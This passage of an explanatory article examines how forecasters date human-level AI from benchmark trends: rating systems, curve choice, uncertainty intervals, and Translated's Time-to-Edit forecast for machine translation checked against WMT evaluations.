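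Ratings also depend on the choice of prompts. Artificial Analysis renews its prompts every month and retires those on which the higher-rated model no longer wins more often than chance. This keeps the leaderboard informative about current models, but it also widens the rating gaps between them. Suppose two models do equally well on half of the prompts, and the better one wins 80% of comparisons on the other half. It wins 65% overall, a lead of about 108 points. If the site retires the first half, the win rate rises to 80% and the lead to about 241 points, although neither model has changed.

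Users also change the mix of prompts. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports that Google's image model nano-banana brought in so much traffic in September 2025 that requests to generate images appeared in the data for a test of how well models understand images. LMArena filtered out those votes.

The ratings also reflect voters' taste. When Arena adjusted its text ranking for the length and style of the answers, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. That analysis covered only text, but people judging pictures may well be swayed by surface appeal too. A developer that learns what voters like can raise its model's rating without making any improvement that an art director would pay for.

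### Tests of prompt-following

A voter may choose a beautiful picture that leaves out half of the request. Prompt-following tests instead use prompts with details that a grader can check, such as four green bottles to the left of a radio, with the word PEARS on each label. The grader checks the objects, count, position and text. The score is the share of pictures that pass, so it cannot exceed 100%.

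People can grade the output, but software is faster and cheaper. An object detector can count the bottles in a picture, a text-recognition program can read the labels, and an AI model that accepts images can answer questions about the whole picture. CLIP Score is simpler. According to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), it converts the picture and the request into two lists of numbers and calculates how closely they point in the same direction. It is useful for checking the general subject, but a picture with three bottles may score almost as well as one with four. The same paper uses a similar measure, CLAP Score, for audio.

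ImageReward is trained on human feedback to predict which pictures people would prefer. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* reports that ImageReward agrees with human rankings better than FID or CLIP Score. However, the votes it was trained on were for pictures by earlier systems, so using it to score later systems assumes that people's reasons for preferring a picture haven't changed.

A grader's mistakes can also put a false ceiling on scores. Suppose a grading program passes 90% of correct pictures and 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time scores 50%, which is accurate, but a perfect model scores only 90%. If a model improves from 95% to 99% correct, its score rises from 86% to about 89%, so a forecaster might mistake the program's limit for a stall in progress below the human level.

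Simple requests no longer separate the best models well. Artificial Analysis writes complex prompts for its video tests because the leading models "handle simple requests well". Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who developed the video test VBench-2.0, say earlier tests measured "superficial faithfulness", meaning attractive frames, smooth motion and adherence to simple prompts. A clip can have all of these qualities even if the events in it don't make sense.

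Harder prompts can make progress visible again. Suppose a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, and its successor 99%. On a test with one detail per request, the score rises by only four points. If each request has ten independent details and all must be correct, the first model passes 60% of requests and the second 90%. The improvement is the same, but on the first test little seems left to gain. When researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one, the new scores start lower and don't form a single trend with the old ones.

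Video quality is hard to measure automatically. *AIGV-Assessor* introduced a dataset of 36,576 generated videos because existing quality models generally failed to judge unrealistic objects and unnatural movements accurately. On *VABench* (2026), a test for video with sound, the artistry scores of nine systems and settings that started from an image all lie between 3.93 and 3.98. Either their output is almost equally artistic or the measure doesn't capture their differences, and in both cases the scores are a poor basis for a trend. Artificial Analysis bases its video ratings on human judgments instead, but the raters only watch clips of about 10 seconds.

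Developers increasingly report prompt-following as a rating too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a gain of 79 points overall and 91 for text rendering over the previous version. A 91-point lead means voters would prefer the newer model's lettered pictures about 63% of the time. It doesn't measure how often the words are spelled correctly, which a client ordering Linearity's festival poster would need to know. Such ratings have no ceiling at 100%, but they compare models with each other rather than with a fixed standard of a correct picture.

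### The same progress on two scales

In the September table from Artificial Analysis, DALL·E 2 has a rating of 542, DALL·E 3 has 776 and GPT Image 1 has 1010. Each of the two later models happens to be 234 points above its predecessor. The table below adds three hypothetical models at the same 234-point intervals and gives each model's expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev].

| Model | Rating | Expected win rate against FLUX.2 [dev] |
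|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 542 | 7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 776 | 22% |
| GPT Image 1 | 1010 | 51% |
| Imaginary model 1 | 1244 | 80% |
| Imaginary model 2 | 1478 | 94% |
| Imaginary model 3 | 1712 | 98% |

The ratings form a straight line when plotted model by model, while the win rates form an S-shaped curve because their formula can never give a value above 100%. The first two steps add about 15 and 30 percentage points to the win rate, which looks like acceleration, and the three imaginary steps add 29, 14 and 4, which looks like a slowdown. Even the ratings of the real models don't form quite a straight line when plotted against time, since the first step took about 12 months and the second about 19.

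The position of the S-curve depends on the opponent. Against GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst instead of FLUX.2 [dev], the same three OpenAI models have expected win rates of 2%, 8% and 26%. GPT Image 1 is past the halfway mark against FLUX.2 [dev] but still on the steepening part of the curve against Sunburst.

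## Fitting a curve and reading off a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a human line and a measure, getting a date takes five more steps:

1. Collect scores from the same test for systems of different ages, and give each score a date, usually the day the developer announced the system.
2. Keep every system, or only those that set a record.
3. Choose a scale. The forecaster can fit the scores as they are or transform them first, for example by taking logarithms.
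4. Fit a curve. The usual method is least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between it and the scores.
5. Solve for the crossing date.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI evaluation organisation METR, applied these steps to software in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measured each model's 50% time horizon, which rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days. Their central estimate was that AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, in mid-2029.

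### All systems or only record-setters

A trend fitted to every system shows how typical systems perform. If developers release many small models in one year, the average may fall even though the best system has improved. Most forecasters want to know when any system will surpass human work, so they fit the trend only to systems that scored higher than all earlier ones.

Record scores tend to include some good luck, because luck helps systems set them. A series of records also hides stalls. Suppose the best new system in each of six successive half-years scores 20%, 28%, 36%, 35%, 34% and 35%. Only the first three scores are records. A line through them rises 16 points a year and reaches 50% about ten months after the third test, which is before the sixth test. A line through all six scores rises about 5 points a year and reaches 50% about 2.3 years after the sixth test. Forecasters who prefer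 records can avoid this problem by plotting the best score so far at regular intervals, so that a stall appears as a flat stretch.

### Four curves

Suppose a system that composes film music wins 10%, 20% and 35% of blind comparisons with professional composers in three yearly tests. The human line is 50%. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first test, y is the score, h is the human line and K is the ceiling. The other letters are fitted parameters.

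| Curve | Formula | Crossing date t* | Years from the last test to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | (h − a)/b | 1.3 |
| Exponential | y = A·e^(bt) | (ln h − ln A)/b | 0.5 |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | m + ln(h/(K − h))/r | 0.8, if K = 100% |
| Gompertz | y = K·exp(−c·e^(−dt)) | ln(c/ln(K/h))/d | 1.1, if K = 100% |

The best-fitting straight line is y = 9.2 + 12.5t. It reaches 50% at t* = (50 − 9.2)/12.5 ≈ 3.3, which is 1.3 years after the last test at t = 2. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as Time to Edit, because the slope b is then negative.

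An exponential curve grows by the same percentage each year. It suits a measure with no upper limit, such as a time horizon, but not a win rate. In this example, the curve passes 100% only 1.6 years after the last test.

The logistic curve is the usual S-curve. It starts out almost exponential, is steepest at half its ceiling and then flattens. If the forecaster fixes the ceiling K, a simple transformation turns the curve into a straight line. For a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds ln(y/(100 − y)) are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.62 in the three tests, a gain of about 0.79 a year. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, which the line reaches at t ≈ 2.8. The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but it is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling and approaches the ceiling more gradually, so it reaches 50% later.

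Each of the four curves comes within 1.7 percentage points of all three scores, so the fit gives little reason to prefer a date half a year away to one more than a year away.

### Why early data barely constrain a ceiling

No system can win more than 100% of comparisons, but its ceiling could be lower. The method behind it may have limits, or some judges may recognise machine-made music and always vote against it. Here are three logistic curves for the film-music system with different ceilings:

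| Ceiling | Fitted values for the three tests | Years from the last test to 50% | Expected score a year after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1%, 19.8%, 35.2% | 0.8 | 54% |
| 60% | 9.8%, 20.5%, 34.7% | 1.3 | 47% |
| 45% | 9.4%, 21.7%, 34.4% | Never | 41% |

If each test consisted of 200 comparisons, chance would typically move a score of 20% by almost 3 points. That is more than the largest gap between these curves and the data, so the forecaster can't determine from the three tests which ceiling is right. A fourth test would help, but the system might already have passed the human line by then.

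The forecaster could instead estimate the ceiling from the data. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% passes exactly through all three scores and reaches 50% after 0.9 years. But if the system had won 66 of its last 200 comparisons instead of 70, its last score would be 33% and the best-fitting ceiling would fall to 57%. With 74 wins, the score would be 37% and the ceiling 133%, which is impossible. With 60 wins, the ceiling would be 40%, and the curve would never reach the human line.

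Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain this with the equation behind the logistic curve:

rate of growth = k × y × (1 − y/K).

The factor in brackets slows growth as y approaches K. When y is small compared with K, the factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential with growth rate k. Early scores therefore provide good evidence about k but hardly any about K. At a win rate of 10%, the factor is 0.90 for a ceiling of 100% and 0.78 for a ceiling of 45%, and a slightly higher k for the lower ceiling makes up for the difference.

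Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curves in which the ceiling does not slow growth until the curve is halfway to it. Until then, curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical, so even unlimited, noiseless data could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to such a process still gives a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the formula rather than the data. They call this "spurious certainty".

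They simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from five noisy points in the early half of the curve, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are less reassuring than they may seem, because the method assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They add that a single estimate is far less certain than the average of 500. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data cover only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

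Fitted curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Theodore Modis, who wrote the practical advice on S-curves in the encyclopaedic *Forecasting* (2020), warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He recommends making several fits that weight the data differently and favours the one with the highest ceiling, if the forecaster can justify it. This corrects for the bias, but a forecaster who expects rapid progress can also use it as an excuse to pick the most dramatic curve.

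The curve's ceiling eventually becomes clear with more data, but *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by then most of the development has already happened and there is little left to forecast.

A ceiling may also apply only to one method. An S-curve fitted to the faces that GANs produced might have given an accurate limit for GANs, but the forecast would still have been wrong because diffusion models had replaced them by 2022.

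### How uncertain the date is

Even if the forecaster has the right kind of curve, noise in the scores makes its position and slope uncertain. For a straight line, error propagation gives an approximate standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the date:

SE(t*) ≈ (1/|b|) × √(s² + (t* − t̄)² × s_b²)

Here t̄ is the average date of the data, s is the standard error of the average score, and s_b is the standard error of the slope. The error in the slope matters more the further the crossing date lies from the data. The approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of t*. (The multiplier of two is for large samples. With only three tests, it should be about 12.7.)

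This interval is always symmetric, but errors in the date are not. If the slope is twice as steep as the forecaster thinks, the remaining wait is halved. If the line is flat, the wait never ends. An alternative named after the British statistician Edgar Fieller handles this correctly. Fieller's interval includes every date t at which the fitted line lies within two standard errors of the human line:

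|a + bt − h| ≤ 2 × √(s² + (t − t̄)² × s_b²)

Suppose scores rise by 5 points a year and their average is 20 points below the human line, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The best estimate for the crossing is four years after the midpoint of the data. The table shows both intervals, in years from that midpoint, for three values of the slope's standard error.

| Standard error of the slope | Approximate interval | Fieller's interval |
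|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 2.3 to 5.7 | 2.7 to 6.8 |
| 2 points a year | 0.7 to 7.3 | 2.2 to 20.1 |
| 3 points a year | −0.8 to 8.8 | From 1.8, with no upper end |

In the second row, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points a year, so a gain of 20 points could take anywhere from about 2 to 20 years. In the third row, the plausible slopes include zero, so the data are consistent with the score never reaching the human line. (Strictly, this interval also contains dates about 20 years or more before the midpoint, which correspond to a falling line.) The approximate interval still ends at 8.8 years, which is badly misleading.

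The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the crossing date by resampling the data instead of using the formulas. The forecaster draws a new data set at random from the old one, allowing the same item to appear more than once, then fits the curve again and notes the crossing date. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the dates form an interval. If some rounds produce a flat or falling line, the forecaster has to count them as "never", because leaving them out would make the date look more certain than it is.

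Kwa and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, each time redrawing the groups of related tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts at each task. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon but leaves the slope much the same.

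An error in the slope also shifts a forecast more when the date is further away. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an earlier model with a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take only 0.6 years more, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

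The date still depends somewhat on the starting point. A month-long horizon is about 6.5 doublings beyond o3's 110 minutes, so counting from o3 at 207 days per doubling gives the end of 2028. The published estimate is half a year later because o3 was above the fitted line. In their conclusion, Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, but their introduction extends it to mid-2031. They say most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether it holds for real work, which these calculations don't cover.

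### Error in the choice of curve

A bootstrap refits the same kind of curve every time, so its interval leaves out the possibility that the curve is wrong. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) showed how much this can matter in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, where they fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models out of 28 in METR's data, which by then ran to November 2025. The logistic curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow, whereas METR's exponential never slows.

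The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Missing a 110-minute horizon by 10% is an error of 11 minutes, which squares to 121. Putting GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2 is an error of 0.3 minutes, which squares to 0.09. The most recent models therefore almost entirely determine a curve fitted on the raw scale, whereas on the logarithmic scale the tenfold error counts for far more than the 10% one.

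Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed turning point. Sandberg and colleagues had warned that S-curve fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, regardless of where they really are. They cite forecasts of peak oil production, which has repeatedly seemed imminent while global output kept rising. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, puts Ge and colleagues' curve first among plateaus that forecasters announced too early, pointing to the next model released after their analysis.

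Ge and colleagues had better support for their more modest claim that their data could not rule out a plateau. They also modelled a language model's basic ability and its trained reasoning as separate S-curves, with the horizon depending on their product. The resulting projections stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened. Two curves can therefore agree throughout the data and for months afterwards, yet give very different dates for reaching a human level far beyond the data.

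Forecasters can allow for this by averaging over several curves. They should average the probabilities rather than the dates, since one of the dates may be "never". If curve i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

P(crossing by date T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + …

where Pᵢ(T) is the probability of a crossing by T if curve i is right. The forecaster can get it from a bootstrap for each curve. In the film-music example, suppose four curves have equal weight and the bootstraps give these invented probabilities:

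| Curve | Crossing within one year | Crossing within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Logistic, ceiling 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 35% | 65% |

The average cannot exceed 75%, however far ahead the forecaster looks, because a quarter of the weight is on a curve that stays below the human line. A forecaster who used only the first curve would have been certain of a crossing within two years.

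The weights are partly a matter of judgement. Forecasters often give more weight to curves that fit better, with a penalty for each extra parameter. But Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and found that fit alone was not enough to identify the right model. Equal weights, or weights based on how well each kind of curve forecast similar series in the past, are usually easier to defend.

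Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who know nothing about the process behind a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, if AI has followed its present trend for seven years, the chance of a change within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. A forecaster could use that figure to decide how much weight to give curves that bend soon. The rule is crude, though, and anyone who knows how quickly developers can build data centres has better evidence.

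### Calendar time or training compute

Many researchers put training compute, the number of calculations used to train a system, on the horizontal axis instead of the date, usually on a logarithmic scale. This makes sense if systems improve over time only because developers use more compute to train them.

A fit against compute gives the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the human line, and the forecaster then has to predict when someone will use that much. Suppose a music system needs 64 times as much training compute as the current best one, or six doublings, to match professional composers. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading language models doubles every 6 to 10 months, so the wait would be three to five years. But the growth rate can change. An earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2018, was a doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate the wait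 would be only 1.7 years.

The forecaster also has to predict how quickly better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for the same quality. If that compute halved every year, the six doublings at 6 to 10 months each would take about 2 to 2.7 years instead of 3 to 5. Other inputs need forecasts too, including money, chips, training data and the compute used to answer requests. The o1 and o3 models increased this last input considerably, and a curve fitted only to training compute would miss the resulting improvements.

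A fit against the calendar doesn't need these separate forecasts, but it assumes that all the inputs together will keep having the same effect. Kwa and colleagues note that training compute grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the leading models of 2025, and they are unsure whether there is capacity for many more such increases in the next five years. They expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and better algorithms to make up part of the loss. If the trend were plotted against compute instead, a slowdown in spending would delay the date without changing the curve.

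Forecasters often fit the trend against calendar dates because the dates are public. Ge and colleagues say that too little information is available about leading language models to separate the effects of data, training methods and architecture. A sensible compromise is to fit the calendar trend and then work out how much compute it requires by the crossing date. If nobody could plausibly pay for that much compute, the date is too early unless algorithms improve unusually fast.

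### Hyperbolas

Some forecasts of runaway progress use a hyperbola:

y = c + k/(T − t).

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and y grows without limit, whereas an exponential curve is finite on every date. A forecaster who chooses a rising hyperbola has therefore assumed that there is a date when y becomes infinite, and the data only determine when that date falls.

For example, the hyperbola y = −40 + 300/(6 − t) passes exactly through the film-music scores of 10%, 20% and 35%. It reaches 50% eight months after the last test and 100% after 1.9 years. Four years after the last test, the predicted win rate becomes infinite, which is impossible. The height of the human line, h, also matters much less, because the crossing date, T − k/(h − c), comes before T however high the forecaster sets h.

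*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, fitted hyperbolas to five series, including test scores, the price of AI output and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For four of them, the fit kept improving as the date at which the curve goes to infinity was moved later, so the best-fitting date was the latest one the blogger tried, and the hyperbola was in effect a straight line. Only the count of papers produced a best-fitting date within the range, in 2034, so the forecast measures researchers' excitement more than the ability of machines. The date did not change when the blogger corrected three wrong test scores after publication.

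An infinite value can be meaningful. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that could do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But they found that a hyperbola fitted the horizons from 2019 to 2025 poorly.

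## The forecast of human-level machine translation from editing time

In 2022, the Rome-based translation company Translated forecast when machine translation would match the work of top professionals. It had timed translators as they corrected machine output, and their average time per word had fallen in what looked like a straight line. The company extended the line to 1 second per word, roughly the time a professional needs to check an error-free translation. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the result at a machine-translation conference in Orlando, and Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains the method.

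Few trend forecasts have as much data or as clear a threshold for human-level performance. This one uses translation data to predict progress in translation, so it doesn't depend on another kind of output until the company extends it to AI in general.

Translated had a commercial interest in the result because it sells both human and machine translation. In its press statement about the forecast, the company also promotes its translation engine, ModernMT, and predicts that human-level machine translation will bring ten times as many requests for professional translations and at least 100 times as much demand for machine translation (Translated, 2022). The editing times come from the company's own records, so outsiders can check the extrapolation but not the data.

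### How the company measured editing time

The company calculates Time to Edit (TTE) per word of the original text, not of the translation. At 2 seconds per word, a translator gets through 1,800 words an hour.

Translated prefers TTE to edit distance, which counts the changes a translator makes, because a single wrong character can take a lot of thought to find and fix. Marg (2016), in *The Trials and Tribulations of Predicting Post-Editing Productivity*, agrees that edit distance doesn't express time or mental effort, but found that it correlated strongly with translators' measured productivity. Edit distance may therefore be a better substitute for TTE than the company suggests. TTE still has the advantage that a forecaster can compare it directly with the time needed to check human work.

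The timings come from Matecat, an editing program that suggests a machine translation of each sentence for the translator to correct. The company had collected more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. It then narrowed the sample to:

- completed jobs that translators had delivered at a high level of quality
- sentences with no match in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations
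- translations into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese

From these it removed:

- sentences that the translator left unedited
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty
- conversions between variants of one language, such as British and American English
- jobs for large customers, whose customised systems made editing much faster than average

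Translators could choose their translation engine. The early data came from Google's statistical system, which relied on how often phrases matched in existing translations. Google's neural system followed, and after 2018 most translators moved to ModernMT, which adapts to their corrections. The company expected TTE to drop suddenly with each new kind of model, but it declined smoothly, probably because translators switched at different times. The trend therefore describes the mix of engines in use, which was likely somewhat behind the best engine available.

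### Three curves through the same averages

TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that the average time to edit (TTE) fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds at the time of the forecast, and forecasts 1 second in around five years. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives an average of around 3 seconds for 2017 and forecasts that machine translation will reach human level in about six years, in 2027 or 2028.

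At least three plausible curves pass through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022: a straight line, exponential decay towards zero, and exponential decay towards 1 second. The third levels off at 1 second because a translator has to read even a perfect translation. The values and dates below are calculated from the two averages, not supplied by the company.

| Curve | TTE in 2017 | TTE in 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
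|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Late 2026 |
| Exponential decay towards zero | 3.0 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2030 or 2031 |
| Exponential decay towards 1 second | 2.9 seconds | 1.6 seconds | Never; still 0.1 seconds away around 2039 |

The 2017 average fits all three curves. Billions of edits make each yearly average precise, but they can't show which curve the averages will follow next. A reliable figure for 2026 would at least help distinguish the straight line from the other two.

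The straight line takes 4.7 years to fall from 2 seconds to 1, which is shorter than the company's "about six years". Rounding could explain the difference, because MultiLingual describes the latest average as "just over 2 seconds". If the 2022 average was 2.15 seconds, the line takes six years and reaches 1 second in 2028. (MultiLingual also gives the decline as little more than a tenth of a second per year, but its own averages imply about two tenths.)

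### Whether progress had to slow down

*The path to signularity is not linear*, by the translation company Logrus Global, disputes the straight line. It argues that each halving of an AI system's error rate takes exponentially more resources than the last, so TTE should fall ever more slowly and may never reach 1 second. As evidence, it compares two translation models that the company had fine-tuned. The larger had 4.7 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the smaller, but scored only 0.60 against the smaller model's 0.49 on hLEPOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation.

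Translated also believes that each step requires exponentially more resources. It attributes the straight line to exponential growth in those resources, citing computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% annual increase in the number of words translated, and a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of training algorithms from 2012 to 2019.

Leaving the extra data aside, improvements in computing power and algorithms at these rates would together have increased effective computing about 500-fold from 2015 to 2022, when TTE fell by 1.5 seconds. If the relationship held, cutting the last second would take roughly another 60-fold increase. The company calls its explanation an initial hypothesis, and part of it relies on a 44-fold improvement that OpenAI measured in another domain, image classification.

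The two companies therefore disagree mainly about whether resources will keep up with rising costs. Logrus Global's comparison shows what a better score cost, but not how soon developers would pay for the next improvement. Logrus Global also admits that many curves fit the TTE data, which is hard to reconcile with its certainty that the right one shows progress slowing down.

Spending rose for a while. In *The Power of Languages*, Translated announced plans to use 20 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) in 2025. Its new translation model, Lara, had taken 1.2 million GPU hours to train, according to OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years*. The planned amount is about 17 times as large, an increase that few companies could repeat every year.

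### Problems with the sample and the 1-second line

Removing unedited sentences excludes the machine's best work. Suppose edited sentences always take 3 seconds per word and unedited ones take 1 second. If the share of unedited sentences rises from 10% to 50%, the average for all sentences falls from 2.8 seconds to 2, but the average for edited sentences stays at 3. A sentence that once needed a new comma may now need no edits and be removed, so the sentences that remain are harder. The 10-second limit probably hides some progress too, since the early engines' worst suggestions were the most likely to exceed it.

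The company removed unedited sentences because it considered them uninformative about TTE, but removing them makes the 1-second line almost impossible to reach. If reading takes 1 second per word, a 20-word sentence with a single 3-second correction has a TTE of 1.15 seconds. Every sentence in the sample needed some correction, so the average can approach 1 second but can't reach it unless translators read faster. The decay towards 1 second therefore suits this measure better than the straight line.

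A more realistic threshold for human level would be the time it takes to edit a colleague's translation, including correcting its mistakes. The press statement describes the threshold this way, but the account of the method refers to a colleague's translation that needs no editing. Translated has reported about 50 errors per thousand words in machine output, 10 after a top translator has reviewed it and 5 after a second review. The second reviewer still has errors to correct, so must need more than 1 second per word. If editing a colleague's work took 1.3 seconds per word, the straight line would have reached that level in 2025, and the curve that decays towards 1 second would reach it in 2031.

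The error counts also make the gap between machine and human translation look larger than time to edit (TTE) does. In 2022, machine output had five times as many errors as a reviewed translation, but editing it took 2 seconds per word, only twice as long as checking a perfect translation. About half of that time was spent reading, which better machine translation can't eliminate.

Changes in the translators and their software could account for some of the decline in TTE. Translated considers both effects negligible, noting that the time needed for perfect translations was stable and that the number of errors in delivered work hardly changed. However, a translator with years of practice at correcting machine output may deliver the same quality in less time. A software improvement that saves 0.1 seconds per word is small compared with a TTE of 2 seconds, but it's about half of one year's decline.

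How fast people check a translation also depends on who is checking. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how long its annotators took to mark errors in translations and score them. They averaged 1 second per source word for English to Italian, close to the company's line for human-level translation, but 0.3 seconds for English to Ukrainian and 1.5 for English to Russian. A lower TTE could therefore partly reflect less careful reading.

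### The parity dispute of 2018

Four years before the company's forecast, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed their system had achieved human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges scored its output one sentence at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly from those for professional translations.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied later in 2018 by asking professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human versions when judging whole documents. For example, a sentence that calls a company by one name may be fine alone but confusing if the previous sentence used another. TTE partly avoids this problem because translators deliver complete jobs and are expected to fix such inconsistencies.

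WMT now also uses whole documents. For the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues chose texts originally written in the source language, because texts that are themselves translations can distort the results.

### WMT evaluations since the forecast

WMT includes professional translations, called references, in its human evaluations, so annotators can rank them alongside AI systems. The references came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024, according to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*. Two of the 2024 pairs involved languages from the company's sample:

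- **English to German.** Two references ranked 1st and 3rd out of 16 entries in 2022, and the only one in 2023 ranked 1st out of 13. In 2024, two references ranked 6th and 9th out of 19.
- **English to Spanish.** The reference ranked 8th out of 15 in 2024.

In 2025, WMT chose harder texts. References ranked first or tied for first in six of the 15 language pairs that had them, and at least one AI system did significantly better in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI system overall. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the pairs.

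| Language pair | Human translation | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |

A machine translation can score higher than the human reference and still be poor. For Maasai, an East African language, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable. They also caution that the references, though professional, may not be edited as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn translation.

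The result also depends on how carefully people judge. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had 13 professional translators reassess the human reference translation and seven leading AI systems from the 2024 English–Russian test. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and found about seven times as many errors. Two AI systems now had better error scores than the human translation. But on the average of accuracy and fluency, the human translation tied for first, with 83.94 against 83.87 for the best AI system.

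Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have surpassed human translations in accuracy but are still less fluent. Kocmi and colleagues report a similar result from a smaller check of 40 documents translated into Serbian. Gemini made fewer errors than the human translator, but slightly less of its text was exceptionally natural and idiomatic (around 3.5%, compared with about 4.2%).

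The 2026 evaluation is less useful for testing the forecast because it mostly lacks human translations to compare the systems with. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submitted system and to compare translations directly, but said that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built references for 16 language pairs in *In the Blind*, but ten of those pairs had none that a person had written or edited. Rankings for those ten pairs can identify the best system, but they can't show whether it is better than a professional translator.

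### Whether the forecast is coming true

Translated does not appear to have published an average TTE after 2022. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* says that TTE has fallen linearly for over a decade, but gives no number. In March 2026 OKDiario put the time "today" at close to 2 seconds. The article probably repeats the old figure; if this were a new measurement, it would mean that TTE stopped falling in 2022. There is no good evidence on whether TTE has continued to fall linearly since then.

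Translated's error counts for Lara and for professionally reviewed text are probably not comparable. In late 2024, the company claimed 2.4 errors per thousand words for Lara, fewer than the 5 it had reported in 2022 for text that two professionals had reviewed. These counts would suggest that the crossing has already happened, yet Translated still described "language singularity", its name for the crossing, as a future goal. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* has a chart of errors per thousand words, but a note to the chart describes a different quantity, how often at least two of three translators judged a translation accurate.

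The threshold for human-level translation has also become vaguer. Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* defines the singularity as the moment when AI consistently matches top human performance at scale. It doesn't mention the 1-second editing time, so a forecast that uses this definition is harder to prove wrong.

WMT provides better evidence, although it measures quality rather than editing time. By 2024, AI had passed the standard of an ordinary professional translation for English to German and English to Spanish, earlier than any of the three curves implies. By 2025, it still had not reached the standard of a translation that needs no correction. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the top system for a language pair often scored 90 or below on a segment, so a translator would probably still have had something to fix.

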